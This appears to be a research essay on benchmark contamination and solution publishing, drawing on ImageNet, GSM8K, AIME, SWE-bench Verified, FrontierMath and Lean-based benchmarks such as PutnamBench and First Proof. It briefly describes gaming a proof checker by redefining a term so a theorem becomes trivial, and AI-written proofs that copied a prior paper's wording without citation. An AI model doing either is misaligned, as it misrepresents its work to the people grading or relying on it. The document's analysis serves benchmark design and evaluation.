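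To find out whether public benchmarks have shorter lifetimes, researchers would first have to define the end of a benchmark's life, then record when each benchmark reached it, not just whether it did. Ideally, they would record both the day the top system reached, say, 95% of the highest possible score and the day the top five systems became statistically indistinguishable on a question-by-question comparison.

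They would also record when the questions, the final answers and the worked solutions each became public, since these dates often differ. A benchmark like miniF2F starts with some public proofs and gains others years later, so it moves from one group to another partway through its life.

The standard methods for such data are called survival analysis because they come from medicine. Each month, the researchers would count how many benchmarks in each group had lasted until then and how many ended that month. If 1 out of 40 ended in the group with private solutions and 2 out of 40 in the group with public ones, the risk that month was twice as high for benchmarks with public solutions. If it stayed twice as high, they would last about half as long. A benchmark that hadn't ended by the close of the study would count for every month it had lasted, so the researchers could include unfinished lifetimes.

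To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubled risk, the study would need to observe about 65 endings if the benchmarks were split equally between public and private solutions, or about 140 if the split were 52 to 8. Detecting a 50% increase in risk, which would still matter to a benchmark maker, would require about 190 endings even with an equal split.

A comparison of lifetimes would also have to control for difficulty and the pace of AI progress. A benchmark released in 2025 faced much faster progress than one released in 2021, whatever its policy on solutions. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses a statistical method to put many benchmarks on a common scale, because most of them saturate too quickly to show long-run trends. With such a scale, researchers could measure a lifetime in units of progress instead of months. Two benchmarks of equal difficulty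 should then last equally long, even if one came out four years after the other.

Benchmark makers choose whether to publish solutions, and those who keep them private may also write harder problems, which would bias a comparison of lifetimes. The only sure way to remove this bias is to randomize whole benchmarks rather than the problems within one. The makers of several dozen new benchmarks could agree to write all the solutions, then toss a coin for each benchmark to decide whether to publish them at launch or two years later. They would also have to test the same models on every benchmark, since a private benchmark that few people run can look unsaturated only because its fifth-best score comes from an old model.

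A smaller study could use existing benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues estimate each model's ability from its results on every benchmark except the one they are examining. The same method could predict a model's score on, for example, miniF2F. If models released after March 2025 beat their predictions by more on the olympiad problems whose proofs had just appeared than on similar problems without published proofs, the proofs probably helped. Researchers could see this while scores were still well below the maximum, without waiting for a benchmark to end.

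## What happened when answers to other kinds of benchmark leaked or were shared?

No one has run a randomised trial of publishing benchmark solutions in formal mathematics, but experience in other fields gives some idea of how much harm to expect. Developers of AI systems for images, arithmetic and programming have worked for years with benchmarks whose answers were public or available to a single company.

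### Which ImageNet labels were public?

Yousefzadeh and Cao give ImageNet as their example of a benchmark that openness did not harm. They describe its whole test set as public, including the labels. Each label names the object in a photograph, chosen from 1,000 classes.

They are mistaken about which labels were public. *Eval Factsheets* (2025) lists 1.2 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images, with the test labels withheld on a server. The organisers explain in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) that they released the test labels for the 2010 classification task and hid all the others, to discourage people from tuning their models on them. (*Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) states that the test labels eventually came out, which may refer to the 2010 set.)

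Researchers could send predictions to the ImageNet server for scoring twice a week, and in 2014 the organisers wrote that nobody had abused this limit. According to ImageNet (2015), a team from the Chinese company Baidu then used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions in under six months. The team never saw the correct labels, but it could submit many similar models and keep the one that happened to score best. The organisers called the advantage small but potentially significant, and asked the team to stay away for a year. If 200 independent models each had a true accuracy of 95%, the luckiest would score about 0.2 percentage points above the average on 100,000 images, so this kind of leak matters only when the leaders are very close.

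The labels of the validation set were public, and most researchers used that set both to develop their models and to report results. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested whether this had inflated the scores. They collected 10,000 new photographs from Flickr, the original source, and had people check them under the original instructions. Then they ran existing models on both the validation set and the new photographs. The table shows the results for five of these models.

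| Model | Old images | New images | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Scores fell by 11 to 14 points, but the ranking hardly changed. A model that scored one point higher than another on the old images scored, on average, about 1.1 points higher on the new ones. This suggests that years of tuning on the public labels did not cause the fall. If they had, the newest models should have lost the most, since their developers had built on all the earlier tuning.

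Recht and colleagues think their new photographs were slightly harder. When they used only the photographs that the most people had matched to the label, scores were two points higher than on the original set. Scores on two correctly labelled sets from the same source could therefore differ by 14 points. The researchers concede that tuning might have caused the same drop in every model's score, which their method can't detect.

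The public labels also helped the researchers build the new test. They modelled it on the validation set rather than the hidden test set, partly because they could inspect the validation images class by class. ImageNet therefore supports the case for publishing answers when a benchmark is used for ranking and diagnosis. It is weaker evidence about measurement, because even a score unaffected by tuning poorly predicted performance on a slightly different set of photographs.

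Developers used ImageNet's public labels to choose between models and settings. Recht and colleagues describe training directly on the test data as the extreme case of this. The analogy with Lean proofs is limited because a language model trained on proofs from the web is close to that extreme case, which the ImageNet evidence doesn't cover.

### New versions of old mathematics tests

GSM8K, a 2021 set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems, is closer to the dispute about proofs because its worked solutions are also public. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues commissioned a private counterpart, GSM1k. People wrote 2,108 new problems without help from language models, and others solved each one without seeing the intended answer. The researchers kept 1,205 after discarding problems with conflicting answers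 and making further checks.

The new problems were a good match for the old ones. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems and 4.4 new ones. The published solutions helped with the matching as well, because the researchers estimated each old problem's difficulty by counting the calculations in its solution.

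Scores were up to about 8 points lower on the new problems. Phi-2, a small model, scored 6 points lower but still solved more than half of them. The leading models of 2024 did about equally well on both sets. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their developers had filtered the training data more carefully, or that strong models learn to solve such problems whether or not they have seen them. They think the second explanation is more likely because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of inflated scores, and its developers are unlikely to have cleaned the data for just one model.

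A model that can solve 95% of new problems can score at most five percentage points higher on old ones by memorising them. A small gap between the best models' scores on old and new problems therefore doesn't show that they memorised nothing.

Signs that a model had trained on the test problems only weakly predicted how inflated its score was. Zhang and colleagues measured how well each model predicted the text of GSM8K's test problems, as a sign of whether it had trained on them. Models that predicted the text better tended to have more inflated scores, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Llemma's developers had found a few GSM8K problems in its training data, yet its score was barely inflated. Another model, Math-Shepherd, had one of the most inflated scores even though it did not predict the text especially well. Zhang and colleagues suspect that it learned the solutions indirectly,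 from a second model that graded its reasoning steps during training.

By 2025 GSM8K was too easy for the question to matter much. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) call it largely saturated in *MathArena* and look for inflated scores on harder tests. They compare models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of two high-school contests, AIME and HMMT. AIME is better known because it is a qualifying round for the US olympiad.

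Balunovic and colleagues used the human results to adjust for any difference in difficulty between the two years. A model that matched the top 1% of entrants in 2025 should also have matched the top 1% in 2024. On AIME, many models beat their expected score on the 2024 exam, often by 10 to 20 points, and QwQ-Preview-32B beat it by about 40. The differences were much smaller on HMMT. The researchers attributed this to HMMT being less prominent and so less likely to appear in training data. Their explanation fits the experiments in which models memorised a text only after seeing many copies of it.

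The evidence for AIME is good but not conclusive. Each edition has only 30 problems, and all the models answered the same ones. If the 2024 problems happened to suit language models better than people, every model's score would have looked inflated. But that can't easily explain why one model gained twice as much as the others. A gain that varies this much between models distorts their ranking as well as their scores.

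Even new exams can contain problems similar to ones already online. Balunovic and colleagues searched the web and found similar versions of eight of the 30 problems from AIME 2025, mostly easier ones, and of one from HMMT 2025. Models released after an exam may also have seen its answers. GPT-5 scored 95% on AIME 2025, but the model came out about six months after the exam, when the answers had long been public.

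### Remembered fixes and faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from 12 public Python projects. For each task, a model receives a report of a bug or missing feature, along with the project's code from before the issue was resolved. It has to change the code so that a set of tests passes, without seeing the tests. The original programmers' fixes were public before the benchmark existed, so its makers could not withhold them.

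OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having engineers review 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench. In February 2026 it stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: faulty tests and models' exposure to the solutions.

For the first, the company had engineers audit 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

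- In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution might not have. One set of tests imports a function called get_annotation, a name that the task description never mentions.
- In 18.8%, the tests also checked for features that the description left out. One description covers a single bug, while its tests cover three.
- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

These percentages apply only to tasks that were hard for o3. They cover about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If nobody could solve those 82 fairly and all the others were sound, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier, so faulty tests alone could explain why progress had slowed.

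Some of the evidence of exposure came from the same tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter called edit_only, which the description doesn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that this parameter appeared around version 4.1 of Django, the project in question. A fair test doesn't require remembering such details, so the faults in the tasks made memory more useful.

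OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models about every task for up to 15 turns to try to get them to reproduce the fixes. All three did so, at least in part, for some tasks. Some of the published examples are stronger evidence than others. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identification number, reproduced a two-line fix exactly. GPT-5.2 was given a hint that a login function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. Its fix also covered a missing password, which the real fix does too but the hint hadn't mentioned. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted several lines of code word for word, but the fix deleted those lines. They had been in the project's public code before the fix, so quoting them shows that the model had memorized code from the project, not necessarily the fix.

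This evidence doesn't show how much exposure raised the scores. If memory explains all 31 of the nearly impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved, it added 6 points to the model's score, but the model may have guessed some of the missing details. Memory may also have helped on sound tasks, and OpenAI doesn't estimate how much. OpenAI's claim that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure is therefore plausible but unmeasured.

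The tests can also be too lenient. For *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, which evaluates AI systems, asked the projects' maintainers to review AI agents' code changes that had passed the tests. The maintainers would have rejected about half, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. So a score of 80% doesn't mean that a model can produce acceptable fixes for 80% of such tasks, even if it has memorised nothing. METR adds that the agents, unlike human programmers, had no chance to revise their work after feedback.

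The benchmark had therefore failed in several ways as a measure of ability, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now carries the label "Flawed". The benchmark remained useful for diagnosis, because the tasks, tests and fixes are all public and anyone can check OpenAI's examples against the original code.

### One company's access to FrontierMath

FrontierMath, from the research group Epoch AI, consists of very hard mathematics problems that usually have a single number or formula as the answer. Only a few sample problems are public. After the benchmark was announced in November 2024, contributors learned that OpenAI had paid for it. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems, and Epoch AI can't share them with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission.

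| | OpenAI | Other developers |
|---|---|---|
| Main set of about 250 problems | problems and solutions | a few public samples |
| Held-out set of 50 problems | problems only | nothing |

Epoch AI also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, and got it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. Many of the mathematicians who had written problems didn't know who would see them. In a comment on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a member of Epoch AI wrote that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material. Even without training on a benchmark, a developer that can see its problems and answers can use them to choose between versions of a model, as researchers did with ImageNet's validation set.

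The suspicion mattered because OpenAI had reported such a high score for o3, 25%. According to *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, that score shocked even the benchmark's lead mathematician. The post adds that the smaller o3-mini later reached 32% with a programming tool, and argues that people had read too much into the first result.

The held-out set would allow a direct check, but Epoch AI doesn't appear to have published a comparison of scores on the two parts. The check would also be weak for a single model. If a model solves about half of the problems, the difference between its scores on the 250 shared problems and the 50 held-out ones has a standard error of nearly 8 points, so only a gap of 15 points or more would be hard to attribute to chance. The held-out problems might also be harder. Testing other developers' models could help rule that out, because those developers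 had seen neither set of solutions. If OpenAI's models did much worse on the held-out part while the others did equally well on both, access to the solutions would be the most likely cause.

FrontierMath's problems were mostly private, and 42% of them had errors, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. In a June 2026 update, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338, of which 12 are public. Older scores such as o3's 25% are therefore hard to interpret, regardless of who had seen the answers. Readers of PutnamBench reported mistakes within half an hour of its release, but most mathematicians never had the chance to check FrontierMath's problems.

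Unequal access mainly makes rankings less reliable. If OpenAI leads other developers, outsiders can't tell whether the lead comes from its models or from its access.

### Why a number is easier to remember than a proof

What a model has to remember to earn a point differs greatly between these benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What earns the point | Length |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | one of 1,000 labels | a few words at most |
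| AIME | a whole number from 0 to 999 | up to three digits |
| SWE-bench Verified | code that passes the tests | two to seven changed lines in OpenAI's examples |
| miniF2F, olympiad problems | a proof that Lean accepts | 9 to 1,310 lines |

Suppose a model recalls each token correctly 99% of the time, independently of the others. It reproduces a three-token answer 97% of the time, a 40-token fix 67% of the time, and a 900-token proof, which is only about 50 lines of Lean, about once in 8,500 attempts. Like the earlier calculation for proofs, this exaggerates the difficulty for a heavily trained model. It still shows why poor recall is enough to reproduce AIME answers but not most olympiad proofs.

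A vague memory is also more useful when the answer is short. A model that has narrowed an AIME problem down to two candidate answers needs only a slight preference for the right one. In Lean, a model that favors the right idea still has to write the whole proof. But it can use Lean's error messages to repair a half-remembered proof, which it can't do with a half-remembered number.

### How far the cases carry over to Lean

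SWE-bench Verified resembles a Lean benchmark most closely, since the solutions are code and a computer checks them. But its worst problem, models passing unfair tests because they remember the solutions, can't arise in the same way in Lean, because no remembered proof of a false formal statement will compile.

Keeping solutions secret probably protects a Lean benchmark less than it protects FrontierMath. OpenAI has the statements of FrontierMath's 50 held-out problems, but without the solutions it can't be sure which of its models' attempts are right. PutnamBench's statements are public and developers can check attempted proofs with Lean, so they lose much less when the proofs are withheld.

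The size of the inflation on GSM8K and AIME doesn't carry over directly to formal mathematics, because it depends on how many problems a model would fail without having seen the answers. The best models had little to gain on GSM8K. Today's leading provers also have little to gain on Putnam-style problems, since several solved at least 10 of the 12 new ones in 2025. Remembered proofs could raise scores more for weaker provers and on harder future benchmarks.

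Formal mathematics already has a case of unequal access similar to FrontierMath's, because Logical Intelligence has private proofs of PutnamBench problems. If it trains a new prover on them, the prover's leaderboard rank will be as hard to interpret as o3's score was, even though nobody leaked or published anything.

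## What can a benchmark maker do besides publishing everything or nothing?

In the 2024 discussion of leaks, Rute suggested that benchmark makers could hide their problems completely, use new problems for a short time, or choose problems that have no solution anywhere. Makers have since tried all of these, along with milder measures that keep the problems public. Each of these measures should keep scores informative and still let outsiders check the statements and study where systems fail.

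### Asking developers to leave things out

The mildest measure is to split the problems by exam year, as Tsoukalas proposed for PutnamBench. Tsoukalas and colleagues explained at the launch that the leaderboard would probably accept only results that followed the split. The makers could then publish proofs of the older problems for newcomers to study and keep proofs of the recent ones private.

This split makes the test smaller. Each exam has 12 problems, so a test made up of the ten latest exams has at most 120. A score near 50% would have a standard error of about 4.6 points, compared with 1.9 for all 672 problems. Finding errors in the recent statements would be no easier for outsiders than before. The split also depends on developers' honesty, because a leaderboard's maintainers can't tell whether a company has quietly trained on the recent problems.

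Marker strings (canary strings), which let developers filter a benchmark out of their training data, also depend on honesty, but they take almost no effort to add and leave the whole benchmark open to inspection. A marker can also show that a developer didn't filter. If it has 32 random hexadecimal digits, a model given the first half has about one chance in 2 × 10¹⁹ of guessing the second, so a model that completes it has almost certainly trained on a marked file. A model may also fail to complete the marker despite having trained on it, because models often can't reproduce text that appeared only a few times in their training data.

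The marker protects only the copies that contain it. In a Lean file, it would normally be in a comment, so it is lost when someone copies only the proof or runs a program that strips comments. A developer who wanted the proofs could also find them by searching for the marker.

### Private proofs and public results

A maker can also collect proofs privately, check them and publish only the results. PutnamBench already works much like this, since Logical Intelligence sent its proofs to the makers instead of posting them.

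Lean makes submitted proofs easy to check. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes Comparator, a program from the organisation that develops Lean. Comparator compiles the official statement and the submitted proof in an isolated environment. It accepts the submission only if the proof establishes the identical statement, uses only permitted axioms and passes Lean's kernel again from scratch. This catches a submission that redefines a term to make the theorem trivial, without anyone having to read the proof.

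Developers therefore can't get onto the leaderboard with an invalid proof, but outsiders learn little about how systems succeed or fail. Comparator also doesn't detect when the official statement is weaker than the original problem. Makers could help by publishing the length of every accepted proof, since a three-line proof of a supposedly hard theorem is a good reason to reread the statement. The length alone reveals almost nothing about the solution.

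Private checking is harder to trust when the checking program is private too. FrontierMath now has a section of unsolved problems that ask for an object, such as a curve with unusual properties, and Epoch AI has a separate program to check answers to each problem. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page on these problems, anyone can buy access to the programs, but OpenAI is the only buyer so far. Only buyers can test their attempts before submitting them, whereas every developer can use the same Lean checker for free. Adamczewski and Bloom report that Epoch AI removed two problems in July 2026 because the programs for them couldn't reliably recognise correct solutions.

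### First Proof and its encrypted answers

A benchmark maker can also keep the answers secret only until the test is over. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues did this in *First Proof* (2026), which posed ten questions from their own research. They had solved each one with a proof of about five pages or less, but had never posted the answers or presented them in a talk. They uploaded the answers encrypted and released them on 13 February 2026, about a week after the questions. Until then, anyone could try the questions on any AI system, with web search allowed, and they asked participants to share complete transcripts.

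The questions weren't perfectly secret beforehand. The mathematicians had tried many of them on models from Google and OpenAI. They had turned data sharing off, but Google still kept such chats for 3 days and OpenAI kept them for 30.

The experiment produced no official scores. The organisers didn't grade the answers, and nobody checked whether people had helped the AI systems. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a second round in which the organisers ran the tests themselves. They accepted only systems built on publicly available models and ran each for up to 24 hours on rented machines they controlled. About 30 mathematicians then graded the proofs, which were written in ordinary prose, without knowing which system had produced them. The organisers published the problems and solutions only after the grading. They repeated this in October, and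 First Proof (2026) announced the results.

| Batch | Maximum length of human proof | Who ran the tests | Best system | Solved by at least one system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 5 pages | participants | not graded | not graded |
| May–June 2026 | 8 pages | organisers | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| October 2026 | 12 pages | organisers | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

In its later batches, First Proof tested models on problems whose solutions no model could have seen, then published a full record. The *Third Batch* (2026) page links to the human and AI solutions, the referees' reports, the systems' logs and the code that ran the models.

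These records show failures that a score would not reveal. In the second batch, the referees noticed that AI solutions often explained routine steps in great detail but glossed over the hardest ones. Several solutions to one geometry problem repeated wording from an earlier paper by the problem's author, sometimes line by line, without citing it. Keeping a solution secret therefore doesn't stop a system from adapting a published proof of a similar result.

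The arrangement depends much less on developers' honesty, since the organisers run the systems. The questions still pass through the AI companies' servers, but this matters little if the organisers never reuse the questions. Outsiders have to trust the organisers, who accept unrestricted donations from Anthropic and OpenAI. The people who wrote problems for the second batch had to promise not to work for AI companies until after September.

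The main drawback is the labour required. A typical mathematician might produce only a few suitable questions a year, and each batch uses up ten. Ten questions are also too few to measure progress well. The best system's improvement from 7 to 9 is only about 1.2 times its standard error, and the problems came with different limits on proof length. A Lean version would eliminate most of the grading, but people would have to formalise each batch in secret.

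### Theorems newer than the model

Makers can publish statements and proofs together if the theorems are newer than the training data of the models they test. *miniCTX* (Hu, Zhu and Welleck, 2025) is a benchmark of 762 theorems from Lean projects and a textbook. A model receives each theorem with the preceding code, which can run to tens of thousands of tokens, because real proofs often depend on definitions and lemmas from the same project.

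For two widely used libraries, Mathlib and SciLean, Hu and colleagues selected only theorems added since March 2024. A program reads the date on which each theorem entered the project. They distinguish three levels of newness:

- The proof is new to the model, but the model may have seen the surrounding code.
- The proof and the surrounding code are both new.
- The whole project is new.

The recent Mathlib theorems guarantee only the first level, and only for models trained before April 2024.

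Outsiders can study almost everything in a benchmark of newly formalized theorems, including reference proofs for most of them. Scores stay informative until developers train models on more recent data, so Hu and colleagues plan regular updates, using software to extract new theorems. Testers have to trust the developer's stated cutoff date for its training data, including any data used for later fine-tuning, and they have to turn off web access. Even then, a theorem that is new to Lean may be old mathematics, and the model may have learned an informal proof of it from a textbook.

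### Twenty new theorems every six months

A benchmark maker can also combine regular additions with restricted access. The first version of Cao, Qiu and colleagues' *Live Lean Triathlon* has 110 theorems, most from Wikipedia and Wikidata. The team looked for theorems that had no formal proofs online. They supply complete formal proofs for 41 and leave gaps in the other 69. Every six months they plan to add 20 statements, all with informal proofs and some with formal ones. They restrict public release to prevent automated collection, and they block web access during tests.

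Restricted release makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes, especially in the 69 statements without complete proofs. A single update is also too small to separate systems of similar ability, because a score near 50% on 20 new theorems has a standard error of 11 percentage points. Including older theorems makes the test larger, but anyone who has received them could have trained a system on them.

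The benchmark also measures how much a published solution could help. Cao and colleagues gave models 20 theorems in three forms: the statement alone, the statement with an informal proof, and the statement with a formal outline whose steps still needed proofs. Claude Opus 4.7 solved about 40% of the theorems from the statement alone and 70% with either kind of help, though it needed much more time and money with the informal proof than with the outline. DeepSeek v4 Pro, which searched for much longer, solved more theorems from the statements alone than Claude did with outlines. How much a leaked solution helps therefore depends on the system, but 20 theorems are too few to measure the difference reliably.

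### Problems that nobody has solved

A benchmark maker can use open problems, which have no known solutions to leak. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of 7,559 Lean statements that Google DeepMind maintains. Of these, 1,642 are open problems and 2,923 are research problems with known solutions. The rest are supporting statements, mostly simple tests of the definitions.

Anyone can inspect the open problems without spoiling them, and a first proof is convincing even if the developer reveals nothing about the model's training data. The vetted statements also help people check surprising announcements. When someone announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem about polynomials, a formal proof confirmed it using the statement already in the collection.

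The main risk with an open problem is that its formal statement is wrong, since there is no known proof to test it with. Contributors have corrected 291 faulty statements so far. The team regularly runs automated provers on the collection, and most of the proofs and disproofs found this way expose mistakes in the statements. People therefore inspect every claimed solution to an open problem before counting it.

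Correcting a benchmark makes old and new scores harder to compare. In the PutnamBench thread, Eric Wieser argued for making corrections anyway, because models tuned to an outdated benchmark would be less useful to people working with current versions of Lean. *Formal Conjectures* avoids most of this conflict by freezing each numbered version and making corrections only in the next one.

Open problems are a poor way to rank systems when nearly all the systems fail. In the first, modestly funded runs on a fixed set of 100 problems, none of the three systems solved any. Since then, 17 of the 100 have been reclassified as solved, three of them because someone found that the literature had already settled them.

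The difficulty of open problems is also hard to judge, because some are open only through neglect. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) reports that an AI agent resolved 9 of 353 open statements based on questions from the mathematician Paul Erdős. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the nine statements came from seven problems, and that the agent had unambiguously resolved only four of those problems.

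### From 68 unsolved problems to 51

Adamczewski and Bloom designed FrontierMath Erdős to avoid neglected problems. Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and important enough that a solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Fifty of the Lean statements came from *Formal Conjectures*. Each of the five models had one attempt per conjecture, with a $300 budget, a 72-hour limit and no web access. GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures, and the others resolved none.

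Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) page lists 17 of its 68 conjectures as solved by 29 October. Many were solved at once when OpenAI released over 700 proofs that month. Later models may train on these proofs. None of the models tested by then could have, because their published knowledge cutoffs were in June 2026 or earlier. For future models, Epoch AI proposes to leave out every conjecture solved before a model's cutoff and compare all models on the rest.

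This would keep the comparison fair but remove what little it had shown about the first five models:

| Model | All 68 conjectures | The 51 still open on 29 October |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 solved | 0 solved |
| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 solved | 0 solved |

Astra's two solutions are among the 17, so all five models score zero on the remaining 51. The filter tends to remove the problems that are easiest for AI systems. A better model could therefore get a lower score on the reduced benchmark than an older model got on the original.

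The benchmark lost a quarter of its problems in less than three months. If it kept losing a quarter of the remaining problems every three months, half of the original problems would be gone about seven months after August. The real pace is hard to predict because so many of the solutions came from one release. Makers can add new open problems, but those may be solved quickly too. In December, djbinder (2026) wrote in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that AI systems, or people with heavy AI assistance, had solved dozens of open problems in the previous few months.

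Once some of the problems have been solved, the benchmark again depends on developers' honesty. The filter relies on the cutoff dates they publish. It also assumes that a problem is unsolved until someone announces a solution. If a company trained its next model on a proof it had kept private, the model would appear to solve an open problem, and outsiders couldn't tell that it had seen the proof.

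Solved problems still help researchers study how AI systems work. Epoch AI links to published Lean proofs and to full transcripts of some of its own runs. Adamczewski and Bloom ran GPT-6 Astra several times on some conjectures. On a first look, they found that its six disproofs of one conjecture used three distinct arguments, and its four proofs of another also used three.
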